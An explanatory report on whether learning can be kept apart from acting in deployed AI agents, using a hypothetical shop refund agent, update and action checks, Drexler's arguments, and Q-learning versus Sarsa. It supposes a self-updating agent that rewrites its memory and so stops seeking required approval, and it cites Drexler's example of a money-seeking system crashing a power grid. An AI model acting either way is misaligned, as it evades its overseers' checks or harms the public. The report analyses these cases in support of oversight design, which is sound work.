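# Whether learning can be kept separate from acting in autonomous systems with little human oversight

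## What does it mean for a deployed system to learn and to act?

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Most such software today runs on neural networks. A neural network is a web of simple units, and every connection between two units carries a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one affects the other. The weights start out random. During training, a program gives the network examples, or lets it attempt tasks and scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights a little each time until the outputs are good enough. A large language model, the sort of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights and produces text. Deployment starts when the developer puts the model into service for real users.

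The weights of most language models don't change after deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the weights lets testers examine the same model that users later get. Developers still make improvements by collecting feedback, training and testing a successor, and swapping it in, so the learning happens between versions rather than during conversations. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, treat this as a defect. They write that deployed models "learn essentially nothing" and that human experts do the learning for them by gathering new data and rebuilding the model. Testers have more reason to like the arrangement, since test results apply less well to a model that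 keeps changing.

A frozen model can still respond to new information because its output depends on both its weights and its context. The context is the text or data the model is given when it produces an answer, such as instructions, the conversation so far, or a document that the software looked up. It normally disappears when the conversation ends. To carry information over, developers add a memory, which consists of records that the system saves during use and later copies back into the context. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's introduction to the subject, compares this to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

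An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, so a chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists an agent's parts as a model, tools and instructions. Tools are functions that let the model fetch information or change something in another system, such as a customer database. The agent runs in a loop in which the model picks a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result enters the context, until an exit condition ends the run.

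An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its next step. Dupoux and colleagues use the standard notation, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, which means that at time $t$, in situation $s_t$, the policy $\pi$ gives each possible action a probability, and the agent's action $a_t$ is drawn from those probabilities. For an agent that runs on a language model, the policy is implicit in the combination of weights, instructions and memory, so changing any of them can change the policy.

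In this report, a deployed system acts when it produces an output that has an effect outside the system, such as a payment, message, movement or command. It learns when its experience in use causes a lasting change that can alter its later behaviour. Each such change is called an update.

### A refund agent in three designs

An online shop that sells kitchen goods might use an agent to answer customers. The agent can read messages, look up orders and issue refunds. OpenAI's guide gives refund approval as an example of work that suits agents. The shop's rule is that customers must send an item back before they get a refund.

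One morning, several customers report a kettle with a cracked lid and attach photographs. In a few of these cases, a human colleague waives the return, and the conversations end quickly with high ratings. The system could learn from these cases to refund cracked kettles immediately without asking for the item back. That may be a good lesson, but it may be a terrible one if the photographs all come from one person with several accounts.

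In the fixed design, the agent never changes through use, so nothing it learns from one kettle complaint carries over to the next. If the shop's staff notice the pattern, they can rewrite the instructions themselves.

In the reviewed design, the agent writes the lesson as a proposed note and puts it in a queue. A supervisor reads the note, perhaps looks into those photographs, and approves or rejects it. Only approved notes enter the memory.

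In the self-updating design, the agent writes the note directly into its memory. If a customer complains about a kettle half a minute later, the agent gives a refund without requiring the customer to return it.

All three agents pay out money and may do so with no person watching. They differ in what happens to anything learned from their work. In at least one commercial product, a setting determines whether the design is reviewed or self-updating. Anthropic offers a hosted service for running agents, and *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns and rewrites the agent's memory. The customer chooses whether the rewritten memory takes effect automatically or waits for review, a choice that SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported.

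### Two places for a check

A person or a system can intervene at two points between an experience and a later action. An update check happens after the experience but before the update, and reviews a change before it can influence any action. An action check happens after the decision but before the action, and reviews what the agent is about to do, regardless of what it has learned.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of programming agents that change themselves, give a notation that shows where an update check belongs. Let $\mathcal{A}_t$ be the agent as it stands after $t$ rounds of change, with its memory, skills, tools, program structure and weights. It does a task, which yields a record of what happened, $\tau_t$, and some feedback, $f_t$. An update mechanism $\mathcal{U}$ turns these into a proposal:

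$$\widetilde{\mathcal{A}}_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

The tilde marks a proposed agent that is not yet in use. If the proposal passes the update check, it becomes the next agent, so $\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = \widetilde{\mathcal{A}}_{t+1}$. If it fails, the agent stays as it was, so $\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_t$. In the reviewed refund agent, the supervisor performs this check. The self-updating agent formally follows the same rule, but every proposal passes its check.

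To check actions, OpenAI's guide suggests that developers rate every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can trigger a pause before the tool runs. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* gives large refunds as an example of a decision that the guide would pass to a person.

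The two checks reveal different things. A shop with only an update check can see that its agent has learned to give instant refunds for kettles, but it doesn't see the refunds go out. If the shop instead has only an action check, such as a clerk who approves every refund above 50 euros, the clerk sees individual payments and may never see the note that led to them. Each payment could look ordinary, and a refund for a 35-euro kettle would not reach the clerk at all.

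The problem arises when three conditions hold: an update can change what the agent does, nobody reviews the update before it can do so, and nobody reviews the resulting action before it takes effect. All three matter. A fixed agent with no action check also acts without review, but testers examined that same agent, so its mistakes were already present for them to find.

A program can perform either check in place of a person. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which compares agents that evolve through use, includes some methods that run trial episodes on earlier cases before committing an update, to catch changes that make the agent worse. This is better than no check, but how much better depends on what the trials cover, and in any case no person has seen the change. There may also be very little time for a check. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that build themselves a new tool in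 the middle of a task and use it before the task is over. They point out that early adoption makes use of fresh feedback but relies on little evidence, while waiting allows more validation but delays the benefit.

### What counts as learning

Not everyone would accept the definition of learning given above. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses "continual learning", the usual name for learning during deployment, only for changes to the weights. It explicitly excludes memory features and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the context. On this view, the self-updating refund agent has looked something up without learning anything. Transformer also equates learning with updating the weights.

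The narrow sense of learning comes from research that *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve over a series of connected professional tasks, traces back to 1989. Experiments that year on networks trained on one task after another showed that new training could overwrite what the networks had learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it was the field's central problem for decades. Because the problem concerns a network's weights, the field defined learning in terms of weights.

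There is also a good practical argument for distinguishing stored documents from weights. If a stored document misleads the system, someone can delete it. Removing a harmful pattern from the weights would require changing the right numbers among billions, and as the Oxford post points out, nobody knows how to do that reliably.

The wider sense counts any lasting change, wherever the system keeps it. *Continual Learning Exam* puts both senses into one formula. Let $\theta_n$ stand for the weights after $n$ updates, $s_n$ for everything the agent retains outside the weights (notes, skills, stored cases), and $e_n$ for the experience available to learn from. An update is then

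$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

The classical definition of learning concerns changes to the weights $\theta$. For language-model agents, the paper counts a change to $\theta$, $s$, or both as learning. When an agent with frozen weights learns, only $s$ changes, so the result is $(\theta_n, s_{n+1})$.

For a question about oversight the wider sense is the right one, because a note can change what an agent does as thoroughly as a change of weights can. The arithmetic is short. *Memento-Skills* (2026) presents an agent that retrieves a stored skill, carries it out through a frozen model, and then rewrites the skill in the light of the result. Let $\mu(c \mid s, M)$ be the chance that the agent retrieves record $c$ from memory $M$ in situation $s$, and $p(a \mid s, c)$ the chance that the frozen model then chooses action $a$. The agent's policy is the sum over everything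 it might retrieve:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_c \mu(c \mid s, M)\, p(a \mid s, c)$$

The weights fix $p$, but the memory $M$ can change, and when it does, $\pi$ changes too. In an invented example, the refund agent without its kettle note issues a refund before the kettle is returned in 5% of kettle complaints. With the note in memory, it retrieves the note in 80% of these complaints, and in 90% of those it refunds immediately. When it doesn't retrieve the note, it behaves as before. The note therefore raises the rate of refunds before return from 5% to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73%, without any change to the weights.

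An experiment supports the same view. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) learns by writing notes to itself in plain language. When someone removes a technique from the notes, the agent loses the corresponding skill, which shows that the skill depended on the note. The result also supports the Oxford distinction, because it shows how easy a note is to remove.

The boundary between notes and weights may also shift. *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, in Search Engine Journal, describes a research method from Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google. A model using this method holds new information in short-term components while in use and moves it into long-term weights during a scheduled "sleep". Under the narrow definition, such a system would learn only during sleep, although the new information could affect its answers before then.

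Learning through notes still differs from learning through weights. Zhou and colleagues rank updates by depth, from memory and tools through the agent's program structure down to its weights, and argue that deeper changes can influence more decisions and are harder to trace or undo. Notes and weight updates may also differ in what they can teach. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on tasks that arrive in sequence and found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights by reward, coped best when facts changed, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards. Agents that learn only through notes do not yet learn very well. The best system in *Continual Learning Exam*, with its weights frozen, passed 47.7% of the levels when it was given feedback after a failed submission and allowed one revision. Across the 17 set-ups in the test, the median gain from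 this feedback and revision was 5.3 percentage points, some of which may come from the second attempt itself rather than from anything retained.

The wider sense of learning needs limits, or every log file would count. Zhou and colleagues require that the stored record feed back into what the agent does. A customer's complaint that stays in the context for ten minutes and then disappears does not count either. An agent that keeps one context running for a month is a borderline case, but for practical purposes the definition here includes it. Zhou and colleagues also require that the change improve the agent. The definition here includes changes for the worse, because a supervisor needs to know about bad lessons at least as much as good ones.

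### Learning and autonomy

Autonomy is how far a system acts without people, and it is easily confused with learning. The fixed refund agent can be completely autonomous and learn nothing. Composer, a programming model from the company Cursor, is closer to the opposite case, because its weights change often but a programmer directs what it does. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects users' responses to the model's work, adjusts all the weights accordingly, runs automatic tests, and releases a new version as often as every five hours, which is about as fast as weights change in a commercial product.

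Learning can be more or less autonomous. *Continual Learning Exam* describes five tiers. At the lowest, predefined rules determine what the agent learns from, when it updates and how it keeps the result. One tier up, the agent makes those choices as it works, and at the top it also sets its own research goals. The paper places current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex on the lowest tier and says they show early signs of the next. An agent could therefore have considerable freedom to choose what it stores in memory but none to make payments, or the reverse.

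### Three senses of "separate"

Whether learning and acting are separate depends on what "separate" means, and people who disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions.

Learning and acting may be different in concept. Writing a note about kettles and sending a customer 35 euros are separate events, and one can describe either without mentioning the other. It is less obvious that this holds for every system, since some systems learn by acting.

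Learning and acting may be separable by design. This is the engineering claim that someone could build the system so that it can stop learning while it continues to act, or so that updates accumulate but don't affect its actions until they pass a check. The reviewed refund agent is built this way.

Learning and acting may also be separately controlled in a given system, which depends on how an organisation currently runs its agent. Someone must be able to refuse an update without stopping refunds, and must use that power. If a shop buys an agent with a review setting but leaves it on automatic, learning and acting are different in concept and separable by design, but they are not separately controlled, and the note about kettles affects refunds before anyone reviews it.

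## Can a system learn without acting, or act without learning?

Acting without learning is easy to find. A thermostat can switch a boiler on and off for twenty years without learning anything, and the fixed refund agent is a more complex example. Learning without acting is harder to demonstrate, because we usually find out whether an animal or a program has learned something by watching what it does.

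### Rats that knew the maze

Psychologists faced this problem long before learning machines existed. In the 1920s many of them believed that an animal learns a route only if a reward follows the right turns. On that view, an unrewarded rat whose behaviour stays the same has learned nothing.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a test of this in 1930. They ran three groups of rats through a maze every day for more than two weeks and counted their errors (entries into blind alleys). One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on.

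Rats that always found food in a maze soon made few errors, while rats that never did kept wandering. A third group first found food on the eleventh day and until then behaved like the rats that never found any. A day later, they did about as well as the rats that had found food from the start. A single meal could hardly have taught them the whole route, so they had apparently learned the layout during the first ten days but had no reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning, and they drew from it a distinction between learning, which is what the animal acquires, and performance, which is what it does with what it has acquired.

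The main objection is that the unfed rats may have had a reward after all. The experimenters took each rat out of the maze when it reached the end, and a rat may well like getting out. Exploring may also be rewarding in itself. In that case the rats were learning from a weak reward all along, and the food only made them hurry. John Seward's 1949 experiment answers part of this objection. He let rats explore a T-shaped maze with one white arm, one black arm and no food for half an hour, and left them in the maze when they reached the end of an arm. When he later put food in one arm, these rats learned to choose it much faster than rats that were new to the maze. His result doesn't exclude the possibility that rats enjoy exploring, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would.

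The objection is about whether learning needs reward. It weakens the distinction between learning and performance much less, since the rats' knowledge did not show in their behavior until the food appeared, however they had learned it. This is a problem for anyone trying to judge what a system has learned by watching it, because an observer on the tenth day would have concluded that these rats did not know the maze.

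But the rats walked through the maze every day, so they were still acting while they learned, even though they didn't use what they learned. An experiment with babies comes closer to learning without acting. Jennifer Campanella and Carolyn Rovee-Collier reported in 2005 that they had shown three-month-olds two hand puppets side by side, at an age when babies cannot yet imitate. Three months later, an experimenter performed an action on one of the puppets. Babies who had seen the pair together copied the action on the other puppet more often than babies who had not. They had learned to connect the puppets by looking at them, well before they could act on that connection.

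### Drexler on learning and competence

The best-known version of the argument as applied to AI comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that learns and acts much as a person does.

He starts from two uses of the word "intelligent", one for a capacity to learn and the other for competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even though she can't yet do very much, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can do, whether or not the expert is still learning.

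To show that learning and acting can be separated in practice, Drexler describes an expert who cannot form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. The expert might still solve problems brilliantly, and we would still recognise their intelligence, so even in humans competence can continue after learning stops. No thought experiment is needed for software, because each released version can be fixed and developers can add learning or leave it out. Drexler concludes that AI systems "can act without learning, learn without acting", and that they can pass on knowledge by download, without teaching.

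Drexler cares whether competence can be separated from learning because a system could then be extremely capable and still stay exactly as its testers left it. If competence always came with learning, any very capable system would have to be changeable, and a changeable system may be unstable.

The human examples support less of this argument than they seem to. The expert who can't form new memories supports only the claim that a system can act without learning, and only for problems short enough to hold in mind. The same person could not run a laboratory for a month. The child doesn't support the claim that a system can learn without acting, because children act all the time, so the evidence for that claim has to come from the software.

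The premise about software, too, is only that a released version can be a fixed object. The self-updating refund agent has frozen weights but writes its own memory, so it resembles Drexler's expert with a notebook, who can pick up new habits.

### What a reinforcement-learning algorithm does

Drexler argues that learning and acting are separate even in reinforcement learning, where learning seems to consist of acting. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward that indicates how well things went, and becomes more likely to do what earned a high reward. Drexler writes that "this algorithm performs no actions, while a trained agent learns nothing by acting."

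A program that learns to play a video game illustrates what he means. The agent is a network that receives the picture on the screen and outputs a move. The software runs the agent in the game and records each picture, move and reward. The reinforcement-learning algorithm, which makes no moves itself, then uses these records to compute new weights for the network. The agent plays no part in computing them. When training is over, the developers can remove the algorithm and stop calculating rewards, and the agent will play as well as before.

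Drexler adds that modern training usually runs many copies of an agent at once and pools their records. Each copy's next weights come from what all the copies did, so no copy learns from its own experience in any ordinary sense.

Drexler describes the parts correctly, but his point shows only that learning and acting belong to different components. The algorithm performs no actions, but it needs records of actions, and during training the software runs agents to get them. The training system as a whole therefore acts and learns in a loop. The two functions operate separately only if someone has broken that loop, and Drexler himself grants that a single system can combine them. The second half of his sentence also needs a qualification that mattered less in 2019. Once the algorithm is removed, a trained agent's *weights* no longer change in response to its actions, but an agent with a memory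 can still learn.

Language models are a better example of learning without acting than any Eric Drexler had when he wrote *Reframing Superintelligence*. His later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, points out that these models acquired a great deal of knowledge from text, which shows that "systems can learn without striving and acting".

### Q-learning, Sarsa and the cliff

Some algorithms separate learning from acting more finely, letting the agent act in one way while it learns about another. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic reinforcement-learning algorithms, differ almost only in this respect.

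Both keep a table of numbers $Q(s,a)$. Each entry estimates the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carries on. Suppose that at time $t$ the agent is in situation $s_t$, takes action $a_t$, receives reward $r_{t+1}$ and arrives in situation $s_{t+1}$. Q-learning then changes the table as follows:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

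Sarsa uses this rule:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The bracket is the gap between a fresh estimate and the old one. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the fresh estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight later rewards get. The rules differ in one term. Q-learning uses the value of the *best* action in the new situation, whatever the agent does next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent *actually* takes next, $a_{t+1}$. The name Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action, which is the sequence each update uses.

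The difference matters because a learning agent sometimes has to try actions other than the one that looks best in order to discover anything new. A common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability $\varepsilon$.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a small example called cliff walking. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid, starting in the bottom left corner and trying to reach the bottom right corner. All the squares between those corners are a cliff. In the UBC slides *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021), the agent loses 1 point for each move, except that if it steps into the cliff it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, and *SARSA vs Q-Learning* (2025) lists settings of $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

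Q-learning learns the shortest route, which goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down into the goal. It takes 1 + 11 + 1 = 13 moves, for a return (total reward) of −13. Sarsa learns to climb to the top row, cross there and come down at the far side, which takes 3 + 11 + 3 = 17 moves, for a return of −17. *Temporal Difference Learning*, an online tutorial, gives the same two lengths.

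One move shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the agent is on the edge of the cliff, 11 moves from the goal, and the table correctly gives −11 for a step to the right. The agent takes that step and loses 1 point. From the new square, the best action is worth −10. A step down is worth −113, because the agent loses 100 points for the fall and 13 for walking the whole route again. The agent's next move happens to be one of its random ones, and it is a step down.

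The slip does not affect Q-learning's update for the earlier step. The new estimate is −1 − 10 = −11, which matches the old entry, so nothing changes. (The slip does affect the entry for stepping down, as it should.) Sarsa's new estimate is −1 − 113 = −114, so its entry falls from −11 to −11 + 0.5 × (−114 + 11) = −62.5. Later crossings without a slip raise the entry again, but slips keep happening, and Sarsa's estimates for the squares along the edge end up lower than those for the detour.

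The cautious route gives a higher average return during training. An agent walking along the edge moves at random a tenth of the time, and a quarter of those moves go down, so it has a 2.5% chance of falling from each of the ten squares above the cliff. The risk is the same at the starting square, where a step to the right goes over the edge. The chance of at least one fall on the way across is about $1 - 0.975^{11}$, or 24%. With the falls, the repeated walking and some wasted moves, the average return is nearly −50, roughly where Q-learning settles in Sutton and Barto's graph. Sarsa settles at around −25. *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* repeated the exercise and also found Sarsa conservative and Q-learning greedy.

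Q-learning learns the best route while performing badly, because its table describes an agent that never slips, and the actual agent slips all the time. Researchers call this off-policy learning because the algorithm learns about a different policy from the one the agent follows. This property also matters when people interrupt a learning agent. Sarsa is on-policy, so what it learns depends on how the agent behaves. If the programmer gradually reduces $\varepsilon$ to zero, Sarsa also comes to prefer the edge.

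This separation is real, but narrower than a supervisor would want. Q-learning separates what the agent learns about from what it does, but it doesn't delay or check an update before the agent uses it. In the standard set-up, the agent consults its table before every move, so a change to an entry can affect the next move.

### Learning from stored records

If an algorithm can learn about one policy while another policy acts, then someone else can do the acting. Suppose the kitchen shop has records of 10,000 complaints that its human staff handled. Each record contains the situation, what the employee did, how the customer rated it and what happened next. Q-learning needs only these records, so a program can go through them as many times as the shop likes, updating its table without sending a message or paying out any money. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning.

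The program can even learn a procedure that no employee followed. For example, one clerk might always ask for a photograph immediately but take days to decide, while another asks late and decides at once. The $\max$ in Q-learning's rule lets the program combine the early request with the quick decision. Sarsa's rule, run on the same file, would estimate how good the clerks' own habits were.

The weakness is in the same $\max$. If no clerk ever refunded a customer twice, the table's entry for that action still holds its initial value. When that value is too high, the program treats the double refund as the best action and passes the error back to the earlier steps that lead there. An agent that acts would soon try the double refund and correct the value, but a program that only reads the file can't do this, so the error goes undetected until somebody deploys the agent.

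Most of what a language model knows comes from an even simpler kind of learning from records, which has no place for actions at all. Dupoux and colleagues call it learning from observation and write it like this:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{in}}),\, x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a source of data, such as a collection of texts, and $x$ is one item from it. The training program splits the item into an input $x_{\text{in}}$, say the beginning of a sentence, and a target $x_{\text{tar}}$, the next word. The network $f_\theta$ guesses the target, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the guess is, and training looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss. Learning from action is a different problem in their account. There the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

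$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \dots + \gamma^T r(s_T,a_T)\,\big]$$

where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $T$ is the last step that counts. The actions $a_t$ appear in this formula and are absent from the other. In terms of the definitions used here, a network that guesses the next word in a stored text has produced an output, but the output has no effect outside the training program, so it hasn't acted.

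Learning from stored data shows that the *learner* need not act, but other people acted to produce the records when they answered customers as clerks or wrote the texts. It doesn't show that there could be knowledge of refunds in a world where nobody ever gave one. Learning without acting may also work less well. Dupoux and colleagues note that a system of this kind cannot decide what data to collect next and struggles to tell correlation from causation. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, argues more broadly that systems which act will outperform those confined to advice. These limits on performance don't make a passive learner impossible to build.

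### One process learns, another acts

Developers can also keep a system in service and have it improve while the part that acts stays fixed. This takes two sets of weights. The acting process uses one set, $\theta_{\text{act}}$, to choose its actions and sends records of what happened to a learning process. The learning process uses the records to adjust its own set, $\theta_{\text{learn}}$. From time to time the software performs a copy:

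$$\theta_{\text{act}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{learn}}$$

Until the new weights are copied to the acting process, it keeps using the old ones, so nothing in the learning process affects any action. The copy is therefore a natural place for an update check.

Drexler describes this arrangement on a large scale, with self-driving cars as his example. Each car plans and drives by itself but does not learn individually. The cars send their experience to a central development process, which produces new software, tests it and sends it back to all of them. He says Tesla was then producing roughly 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware.

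With $N$ cars on the road, central learning collects a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time that one car would need, and each car bears $1/N$ of the cost of training. If the developers correct a new fault promptly after it first appears, any particular car has at most about a $1/N$ chance of encountering it. A car that learned only from its own accidents could not compete. Drexler expected such advantages to make central learning the dominant form for advanced agents.

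In that argument, he doesn't dwell on the fact that a central process also delivers its mistakes to all $N$ cars, whereas a bad note in one refund agent's memory affects only one shop. His prediction also fits some kinds of knowledge better than others. Every car can use a better way of recognising a cyclist, but a lesson about one supplier's kettles is of little use to other shops, and the shop that learned it may not want to share it. Agents that write their own notes are attractive for this sort of local knowledge, so it can be useful for individual agents to learn even where central learning works well.

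The design also doesn't specify how often the weights are copied or what happens before each copy. A company could copy them once a year after months of tests. Cursor can do it several times a day for Composer, after automatic tests. Another developer could do it every minute with no tests. A diagram of the system would show the same boxes for learning and acting in all three cases, although in the last case almost nothing separates learning from acting.

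### Ability and permission

What an agent can do is similarly separate from what it may do without asking. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that autonomy is a design decision, because developers choose how far an agent involves its user, whereas capability is how well the agent performs on tests. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can have a lot if its task is simple.

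They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which for practical purposes depends on the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

To make the case, they imagine an agent asked to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. They keep its model, tools, computer and task constant and vary the user's role through five levels. An *operator* does the research and asks the agent for a summary or a piece of code. A *collaborator* shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives opinions while the agent plans and carries out the work. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.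 An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

These are sketches rather than an experiment, but they are nearly enough to support a claim about what designers can choose. The more serious challenge is that capability and autonomy tend to occur together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests, and Feng and colleagues concede that capability can influence autonomy. The test they propose in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* shows how hard it is to separate the two. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement until the agent's score passes a threshold. The amount of help the agent needed determines its level. An incompetent agent that never consulted anyone would therefore be assigned a low level of autonomy, even though its developers had designed it to run alone.

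*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) offers a more workable approach, with one scale for what an agent can do and another for the autonomy an organisation allows it. Each level of capability has a maximum level of autonomy, and the organisation can always choose a lower one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) supports this division by observing that more autonomy requires less frequent or weaker outside direction. An agent may therefore become more skilled by itself, but it gains autonomy only when someone loosens its supervision.

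For a learning agent, though, much depends on where the rule about asking for approval is kept. If the shop's payment software refuses every refund above 50 euros until a clerk confirms it, nothing the agent learns about kettles changes that limit. But if the agent's instructions tell it to ask a clerk before any "unusual" refund, the agent decides what is unusual. After forty cracked kettles, it may record in its memory that cracked kettles are routine and stop asking about them. It would then have more autonomy, though nobody had granted it. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that neither they nor others explain systematically how a designer should adjust either dimension.

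A similar problem affects the proposed certificates. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy an agent may have, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew the certificate when any of these changed. If a note that the agent copies into its own context counts as a change to its prompts, the self-updating refund agent could invalidate its certificate several times in a single morning.

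Frozen models, training on stored records and central learners all exist. Any one of them proves that learning and acting can be separate, but no number of such cases proves that they are separate in the system a particular shop has bought. Drexler gives much the same warning about his own argument. He writes that the levels he distinguishes "can be collapsed", and he imagines a reinforcement-learning system with free access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might learn that it can profit from a bet against a company by crashing a power grid.

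## Why are learning and acting so often joined?

Developers can keep learning apart from acting but often don't, partly for convenience. There are also three arguments against separation. An agent that acts can get information that no stored record contains. A system that stops learning goes out of date. The third argument, which is the hardest to answer, is that a neural network doesn't store facts separately from what determines its behaviour, so learning a fact may change how it acts.

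### Learning by trying things

The multi-armed bandit, one of the simplest problems in reinforcement learning, shows how acting helps a system learn. A player faces several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around an average that the player doesn't know. The player wants the largest total reward from, say, 50 presses. Each press can either exploit, by using the button that has given the best rewards so far, or explore, by trying another to find out what it gives. A player who only exploits may settle on a mediocre button after three presses, and thinking longer won't correct the mistake, because the player can only learn what the other buttons give by pressing them.

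A common rule, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest:

$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a) = \bar r_t(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_t(a)}}$$

Here $\bar r_t(a)$ is the average reward from button $a$ so far, $n_t(a)$ is how often the player has pressed it, $t$ is the total number of presses, and $c$ sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose that after 20 presses, button A has averaged a reward of 0.6 over 15 presses and button B has averaged 0.4 over 5. With $c = 1$, A scores 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05 and B scores 0.4 + 0.77 = 1.17, so the player tries B again although its average reward is lower.

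Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control engineer, gave the general form of this problem around 1960 and called it dual control. When a controller doesn't fully understand a process, each action does two things at once. It steers the process, and it yields information about how the process responds. Take a heating system that doesn't know how strong its own heater is. Let $y_t$ be the gap between the room's temperature and the target, $u_t$ the amount of heating, and $b$ the unknown strength, so that

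$$y_{t+1} = y_t + b\,u_t + \text{noise}$$

The controller has an estimate $\hat b$, and its uncertainty about that estimate is the variance $P_t$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then after one more observation

$$\frac{1}{P_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{P_t} + \frac{u_t^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The action $u_t$ appears in both equations. If the heater stays off, $u_t = 0$ and the controller learns nothing about $b$, no matter how many temperature readings it takes.

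A controller that looks only one step ahead and minimizes the expected squared gap chooses $u_t = -\hat b\,y_t/(\hat b^2 + P_t)$. If the room is 4 degrees too cold and $\hat b$, $P_t$ and $\sigma^2$ all equal 1, this controller applies 2 units of heat, while one that treated $\hat b$ as exact would apply 4. The smaller action cuts the variance from 1 to 0.2, and the larger one would have cut it to about 0.06. The controller's caution therefore slows its learning about the heater, which keeps it cautious for longer. Feldbaum's ideal controller accounts for how each action affects both the temperature and learning over the whole run, but for most realistic problems nobody can compute it exactly.

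### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern extends the point from heaters and buttons to AI in general by comparing "tool AIs", which only give advice that people carry out, with "agent AIs", which act for themselves.

The argument is partly economic. If the person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Competitors who remove the person can exceed that limit, so they will win, at least until something goes wrong.

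Gwern also argues that agents should be better at learning. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so in principle it can't do worse than a tool, and it will do better wherever acting helps. Gwern admits that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time to benefit from its experiments. That is a strong assumption for an agent that learns by issuing wrong refunds.

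The examples support joining learning and acting more strongly than the proof does. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess and improves on it does learn to grip. Records of human experts lack the worst mistakes because experts avoid them, just as the shop's clerks never tried the double refund. AlphaGo, the Go program, reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in human games, then surpassed all human players by playing against itself.

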